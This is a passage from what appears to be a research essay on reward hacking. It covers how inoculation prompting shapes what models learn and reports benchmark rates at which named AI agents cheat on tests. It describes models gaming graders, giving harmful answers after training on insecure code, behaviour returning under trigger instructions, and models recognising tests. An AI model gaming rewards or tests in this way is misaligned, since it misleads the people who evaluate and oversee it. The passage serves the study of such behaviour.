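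A more mechanical explanation requires no inference about the teacher. When a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$, training on an example of that answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to $1 - p$. If the model would cheat 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt, $1 - p$ is 0.95. If the instruction already makes it cheat 90% of the time, $1 - p$ is only 0.1, so training changes the model little. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest something similar, and add that a trained model may learn to show the behaviour only when some feature of the context triggers it.

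The evidence for the mechanical explanation is mixed. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also protected better against learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, which fits the explanation. In the fifth, the programming model above, the instructions worked even though none of them made the model cheat before training.

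Several results fit poorly with the idea that the network infers what its trainers want. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against learning to flatter users, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective, though a person working out a teacher's intentions would hardly notice the difference. Training under an instruction can also fail to confine the learned behaviour to that instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that were trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and later gave harmful answers under some harmless instructions too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the training instruction, or a paraphrase of it, can bring the behaviour back.

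Inoculation prompting supports part of the case for reading a reward in context. What a model learns from a training signal depends on the context in which it receives the signal, and developers can use this. But the features of that context that affect learning may be quite different from the ones developers consider relevant. In inverse reward design, the designer supplies the development environment and the robot reasons about it explicitly. In inoculation prompting, training determines which features of the prompt matter, and nobody has specified them.

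### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan has launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents hack their rewards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, 0.8%, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures for the best and worst models.

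| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was again among the more honest models, but it cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The next best model cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%. The British government's AI Security Institute ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of several slightly older models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus.

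These figures do not show why a model cheats. A high rate could come from a grader that rewarded shortcuts in training, from a model that reasons about graders in general, or from unclear rules in the test. A low rate could mean that the developer's rewards matched the intended tasks, that the developer trained the model against cheating, or that the model recognised the test. The models differ in so many ways that comparing their rates cannot separate these explanations. Højmark and colleagues could attribute a change in behaviour to beliefs about the grader because their two copies of a model differed in little else.
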